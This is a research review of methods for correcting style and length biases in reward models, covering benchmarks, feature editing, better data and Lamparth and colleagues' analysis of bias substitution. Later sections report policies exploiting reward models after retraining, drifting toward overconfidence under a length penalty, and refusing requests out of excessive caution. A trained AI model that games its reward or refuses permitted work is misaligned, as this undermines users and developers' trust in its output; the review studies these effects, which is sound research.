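### RM-Bench as a yardstick

RM-Bench pairs a better answer with a worse one for each prompt and presents both in three styles, ranging from short and plain to long with Markdown. The two answers have the same style in the Normal setting. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy setting and the plainer one in the Hard setting.

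Let q be the quality difference a model detects in favour of the better answer, and s its bonus for the more elaborate style. The model is right on Normal if q > 0, on Easy if q + s > 0, and on Hard if q − s > 0. With no style bonus, all three scores should be about equal. A good correction therefore raises Hard and lowers Easy until both are close to Normal. If Hard ends up well above Normal, the model now gives a bonus to the plainer style.

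### Editing features and neurons

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, remove a preference for Markdown with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a model's internal state into a large dictionary of features, of which only a few are active at once, and then rebuilds the state from them. Its training minimizes

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ · (sum of the features' activations).

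The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero, which tends to give each remaining feature a recognizable meaning. The researchers found one feature that responds to the asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

SteerRM needs 500 answers, each with and without Markdown, and existing sparse autoencoders for the base model. It finds the features that Markdown activates strongly and consistently, sets the top ten to zero, and passes the rebuilt states on through the reward model. This requires no training, but scoring takes more computation because states in the early layers must be encoded and rebuilt. Rebuilding is also imperfect, and across those layers it changed scores by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 points even before any feature was removed.

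As a comparison, Sun and colleagues directly subtracted the average difference between the states for Markdown and plain answers, which reduced overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. They conclude that the features must be separated first. But this result isn't evidence against the probe deletion, which is a different operation. They subtracted the same vector from every answer's state in several early layers, and later layers can turn that change into large errors. Subtracting a fixed vector from the final state, just before a linear layer, would lower every score by the same amount and leave the rankings unchanged.

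Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons. Their method, CIRM, uses 500 examples from RewardBench to measure how closely each neuron's activation follows five features: length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It then fixes the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values, so that they contribute the same amount to every answer. This aims to estimate the scores if the answers didn't differ in these features. CIRM requires no retraining, but it needs preference labels to choose how many neurons to fix. It fixed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, and 0.085% in FsfairX, a larger model.

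Shinoda and colleagues also tested length calibration and a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in percent.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Llama-based models, average | None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 |
| | SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 |
| GRM | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 |
| | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 |
| | Fixed length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 |
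| | Length calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 |
| | CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 |
| | Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 |
| | Length calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 |

Length calibration gives FsfairX by far the highest Hard score, but it overcorrects, so the model does 20 points better when the better answer is plain than when it is elaborate. The same method works almost perfectly on GRM, where all three scores are within about three points of each other.

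Some of the Easy score comes from the style bonus, so removing the bonus has to lower it. Shinoda and colleagues treat lower Easy scores as a drawback and present CIRM as a way to avoid the trade-off, but CIRM kept the Easy scores high mostly by leaving the preference for style in place. SteerRM closed about 30% of the gap between Easy and Hard while losing one point on Normal.

CIRM looked better when the researchers used the reward models to label data for training policies with DPO. It raised length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in all four combinations of reward model and policy, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The fixed penalty raised them more, by 2.8 to 7.0 points, but it lowered the ordinary win rate in all four combinations, while CIRM lowered it in only one.

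### Choosing the correction for each dataset

Liu and colleagues designed BiasReducer to choose its corrections according to the answers it has to score. It starts from about 67,000 preference pairs and seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. With the help of text measurements, such as word counts, and of rewrites that strengthen or weaken most of the attributes, it learns to read each attribute from the internal state. It then finds the direction C in which the state varies with the attribute, and edits the final layer's weights:

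w′ = w − λ · [(w · C) / (C · C)] · C.

At λ = 1, this is equivalent to the deletion in *One Bias After Another*, because removing a direction from w has the same effect on a linear score as removing it from h. For each attribute, BiasReducer picks the λ that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than two points. For a new set of answers, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits. This step needs a batch of the answers in advance but no preference labels.

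On RM-Bench's Hard setting, BiasReducer raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, while further training with the RRM method raised it to 56.8%. Liu and colleagues report no Easy or Normal scores, so the gain could include some overcorrection. One model gained 9.2 points on Hard under the limit on lost accuracy, but 22.8 points with a single edit at λ = 1 and no limit.

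Arena-StyleConflict, the test set introduced with BiasReducer, rewards any preference for shorter answers. It contains 1,000 pairs from Arena votes in which the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much Markdown. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%, while BiasReducer raised average accuracy from 32.8% to 50.8%.

Results from policy training are more informative. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with both the original reward model and an edited one. Training with the edited model produced shorter answers (285 words instead of 331 for one policy, and 291 instead of 318 for the other). Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of these answers higher for the first policy and about equal for the second. But Lamparth and colleagues found that two corrections to finished reward models failed under optimization.

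BiasReducer often chose different attributes for different datasets. For one Skywork model, sycophancy ranked first on RM-Bench and length ranked first on Arena-StyleConflict. Length ranks higher when the paired answers differ more in length, and Arena-StyleConflict consists entirely of such pairs, so this result doesn't necessarily show that the weight on length depends on the task.

### Better training data

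New training data has produced a larger improvement than any of these edits, but it requires far more resources. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that Skywork's 8B Llama reward model scored 49.3% on RM-Bench's Hard setting in version 0.2 and 86.5% in the next version.

Its Normal score also rose, from 74.2% to 95.0%, so the new model is much better at judging content. That alone would raise the Hard score, because a larger q makes q − s positive more often even if the style bonus s stays the same. The gap between Normal and Hard shrank from 25 points to 8.5, but this doesn't show how much of the change came from a smaller style bonus. The old version's Easy score of 70.5% is puzzling, because a preference for elaborate answers should put Easy above Normal. Sun and colleagues measured an Easy score of 88.9% for the original release of the same model.

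The main change was in the data, which grew from about 80,000 preference pairs to 26 million. Both versions build on Llama 3.1 8B, and the new one still uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Its final training run used much larger batches, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that these saved computation without affecting performance. The base model matters too, because a Qwen3 model of the same size trained on the same pairs reached only 70.1% on Hard. The new data came from more than 40 public sources, and if any of it overlapped with the benchmark, that would also have raised the new version's score.

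The amount of data alone doesn't explain the improvement. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while about 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. These comparisons average scores across several benchmarks, so they don't isolate style.

The curation experiments also suggest that missing context makes labels less useful. When human annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also saw a description of what a good answer needed and a guideline for that pair, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and other tools. The experiment didn't measure whether the extra information made the reward model rely less on style.

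Better data left some biases in place. Wang and colleagues found that the new Llama model gave higher scores to triple-spaced text and invented details. It also penalized hedging so strongly that, on mathematics questions, it scored a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one only 0.7% of the time. Deleting the hedging direction raised this to 60.2% and barely changed the model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, which went from 89.4% to 89.3%.

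## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Most tests of reward-model corrections score existing answers. But a policy trained on the corrected score writes new answers, which can have faults the existing ones lacked. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such faults after applying about the simplest correction, a penalty for every token. They call what they found reward bias substitution, meaning that after developers correct one bias, training shifts the policy's answers on some other surface feature.

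### Twelve training runs

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. The reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama model, the same one that gave higher scores to triple spaces and invented details. For an answer of n tokens, the policy earned

reward = reward model's score − λ · n / 100.

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained with four random seeds at each value. At λ = 8, the penalty subtracts eight points for every extra 100 tokens. Training ran for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers sampled four answers per prompt.

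The policies then answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz without answer options, and stated the probability that each answer was right. They also answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The row below it shows the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative.

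| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy, TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error, TriviaQA | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Right answers more confident than wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

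Training against a reward model might make a policy overconfident even without a length penalty. The runs at λ = 0 show that the penalty caused the change here, because they used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps but left confidence and accuracy where they had started.

The model became more overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher confidence for 4. The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. At λ = 4, the changes are at or near the edge of statistical significance.

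It isn't clear why the policy got more questions wrong. A model trained to be brief might refuse more often, and the grader would presumably mark refusals as wrong. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count refusals, but they think an increase is unlikely, partly because no rescaling of the confidence scores could explain the fall in accuracy. They are right about rescaling, but that doesn't rule out an increase in refusals.

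The study also uses TriviaQA accuracy as its measure of true quality, although the policy trained on chat requests. Nobody compared the 170-token and 204-token answers to those requests, and users might well prefer the shorter ones. The penalty did no harm on MMLU.

### Why shorter answers may sound surer

Hedging makes a response longer. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so at λ = 8 a policy gains about 0.7 points by dropping it. It may gain more from the reward model, which penalized hedging heavily in *One Bias After Another*.

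Lamparth and colleagues work through the general case in a simple model. Suppose the reward model's score is

r = a · length + b · confidence + w · accuracy,

and only the accuracy term reflects true quality. Suppose too that the three features follow a joint normal distribution in the reference model's answers, each with a variance of 1. From the exact solution for KL-regularized training, removing the length term changes the policy's averages as follows:

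change in confidence = −a · corr(length, confidence) / β

change in true reward = −a · w · corr(length, accuracy) / β.

If the reference model's longer answers tend to be less confident, the first correlation is negative, and removing the length bonus raises confidence. A penalty that more than cancels the bonus has the same effect, with a larger number in place of a.

The reward model's weight on confidence, b, appears in neither formula. Under these formulas, confidence would rise even if b were zero, just because short answers tend to be confident. Lamparth and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the policy turns to confident wording because the reward model scores it highly, though they acknowledge that they didn't test this directly. Training with the length penalty but no reward model would help to separate the two explanations.

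Correcting one bias can also let another feature decide a single comparison. Without the remark about altitude, the two egg answers were equally good, and the list won on format. If a developer removed the preference for lists, the reward model would still almost never give two answers the same score. Its next surface preference, perhaps for a confident tone, would determine the result, even if the weight on that preference hadn't increased.

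Shorter answers also tended to be more sycophantic in one study. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged that they were. Answers that an LLM judge classed as endorsing the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore make a policy more agreeable.

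The training runs didn't show this. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy switched to a wrong one 58% of the time at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8, with no significant trend. The correlation also depends on the measure of sycophancy. When the models gave only a verdict on each post in a separate query, the verdict had no reliable link with the length of the full answer. The abstract of an earlier version by Lamparth and colleagues described a link that reversed direction when human and LLM judges disagreed, but the current abstract doesn't.

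### Five outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original score with one trained on the corrected score. They look at the change in true reward and in the average of each spurious feature that the correction did not target. A spurious feature is, roughly, one that doesn't affect true quality once the other features are held fixed.

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
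|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They class the runs at λ = 8 as harmful substitution, since stated confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell.

The right-hand column is broader than the word "substitution" suggests, because it includes decreases. If removing a length bonus also led a policy to write fewer pointless lists, and its answers improved, the result would count as contaminated success, even though most developers would be pleased with it.

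Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because it removes something useful, such as the information length carries about completeness. To tell which, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying the correction at several partial strengths. If a weaker version gives a better policy than no correction, the full version was too strong. If every strength does harm, the correction is probably removing useful information.

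The outcome can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias. In one of the paper's worked examples, the score contains a squared length term, so extra length raises the scores of long answers and lowers those of short ones. The estimated weight on length is 1.0 when it comes from typical answers, but −1.4 when it comes from answers that average 1.5 standard deviations shorter. With the negative estimate, the correction adds a bonus for length instead of removing one, and the outcome changes from harmful substitution to contaminated success.

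### What a fixed set of answers can't reveal

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench test reward models on fixed answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

The simple model above, with a, b and w all equal to 1, is enough for the proof. In this example, length, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated among the benchmark's answers. The four reference models differ only in how length correlates with the other two in their own answers. The table shows how each one changes when training switches to the corrected score, with β = 1.

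| Length–confidence correlation | Length–accuracy correlation | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark gives the same result in all four cases, because its answers, their scores before and after the correction, and their true quality don't depend on the reference model. More answers or more features wouldn't help. (The published proof uses a length–confidence correlation of +0.5, so confidence falls in the middle two cases, which the definition also counts.)

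This shows that fixed tests can fail, but not how often. Real benchmark scores still carry some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of up to 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results.

The proof also requires that the benchmark's answers not come from the reference model. If they did, a tester who knew β could weight each answer by exp(r / β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers the reference model rarely produces, because the sample will contain few of them.

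According to a companion theorem, testers can identify the outcome if they also measure the average true reward and the average levels of the spurious features in both trained policies' answers. This follows almost directly, because those averages define the outcomes. In practice, developers don't have the true reward, only judges and benchmarks that stand in for it, and they have to choose which features to track. For example, a check on length, confidence and sycophancy would miss a policy that had started inventing details.

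Average confidence can also stay the same while a policy becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that averages miss such changes, but argue that this matters less for the biases they classify, which mostly show up in averages.

They recommend running best-of-N or a short training run with the corrected reward model, starting from at least two reference models of different origins, and reporting at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers. They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, because the size of the score gaps affects training even when the rankings stay the same.

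### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues then ran a test of this kind on two corrections for length. They tested the calibration that Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which subtracts the typical score for answers of the same length, and the probe deletion from *One Bias After Another*. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models selected the highest-scoring answer with and without the corrections.

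Calibration nearly removed the correlation between score and length across all the AlpacaEval prompts together, which is the usual measure of success. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and the results within prompts were different. The table shows length-adjusted win rates for the answers picked after each correction against those picked before it, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | After deletion | After calibration | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, calibration |
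|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Calibration turned all three Skywork models' preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones. In two of the models, the new preference was stronger than the original one.

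Mixing prompts could produce this. Suppose a reward model scores how-to guides, which are longer, above quick facts, but length makes no difference between two answers to the same question. Longer answers then score higher overall, so calibration deducts points for length and favours the shorter answer to each question. The opposite could happen in mathematics, where hard problems tend to have longer solutions and might get lower scores. Calibration would then add points for length.

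The results on the GSM8K word problems fit this explanation. Before calibration, the four newer reward models had almost no length preference within a problem (correlations between −0.02 and 0.03). Afterwards, they favoured longer solutions (0.07 to 0.15). The AllenAI model's accuracy in picking solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other models' accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

Both corrections had mixed results on AlpacaEval. Calibration made the chosen answers slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for two. The deletion improved them for four of the five models but caused the largest decline with the fifth, the AllenAI model. Some of the smaller differences may come from the metric, because length-controlled win rates are still affected by length. In an earlier study, one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

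The comparison between the two methods may also be uneven. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer co-wrote *One Bias After Another*, so they were testing their own method against someone else's. Their probe came from long and short answers to the same prompt, which suits a within-prompt test, and they ran the calibration at only one strength. When Huang and colleagues trained policies with DPO on calibrated rewards, length-controlled win rates were about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with uncalibrated rewards. The re-test measured only length, so it can't show whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

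### Thirty methods without a full check

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough to establish success by the survey's definition. Twelve found that the trained or selected policy improved, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of features the correction didn't target. Two of those twelve tracked only length, and one tracked length and refusals. Another thirteen didn't measure or isolate the correction's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the policy's answers.

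In the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting. Four are the length-balanced data tested by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues, and the two corrections in the best-of-64 test. The fifth is Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO, which in one setting lowered the win rate on summaries from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called that drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant.

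Much of the evidence for these losses comes from LLM judges. A judge biased toward long answers would score a successful length correction as a loss of quality, so some of the five may have done better than they appear to. The twelve methods with improved policies may also have succeeded without shifting any other feature. The survey shows that researchers rarely check for substitution, but it gives little idea of how often substitution happens.

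### Similar results elsewhere

No one appears to have published a replication of the length-penalty experiment or a direct reply to it, so the full demonstration rests on one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

The closest precedent that Lamparth and colleagues cite is a study by Miao and colleagues, who trained three other models with a length penalty and a different reward model. GPT-4's preference for the penalized policy still declined late in training, and the policy began refusing requests out of excessive caution. That is roughly the opposite of the overconfidence seen at λ = 8, so the side effect may depend heavily on the models involved. But Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and didn't compare how often penalized and unpenalized policies refused.

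*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found something similar after retraining. The researchers collected answers that had exploited a reward model and trained a new one to rank clean answers to the same prompts above them. A policy trained against the new model exploited it too. Its reward kept rising while its scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell. Most of its exploits differed from the earlier ones. This is consistent with substitution, although a second run against the original reward model might also have turned up different exploits by chance.

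A length penalty doesn't always do much harm. *side effects of length penalty in rl* reports on Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, which were trained on mathematics using GRPO with such a penalty. Their written reasoning became more faithful on a test that adds hints to MMLU questions. The researchers saw some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing that concerned them too much. Mathematics answers are usually easy to check, so if the reward came mainly from correctness, a confident tone would not have increased it.
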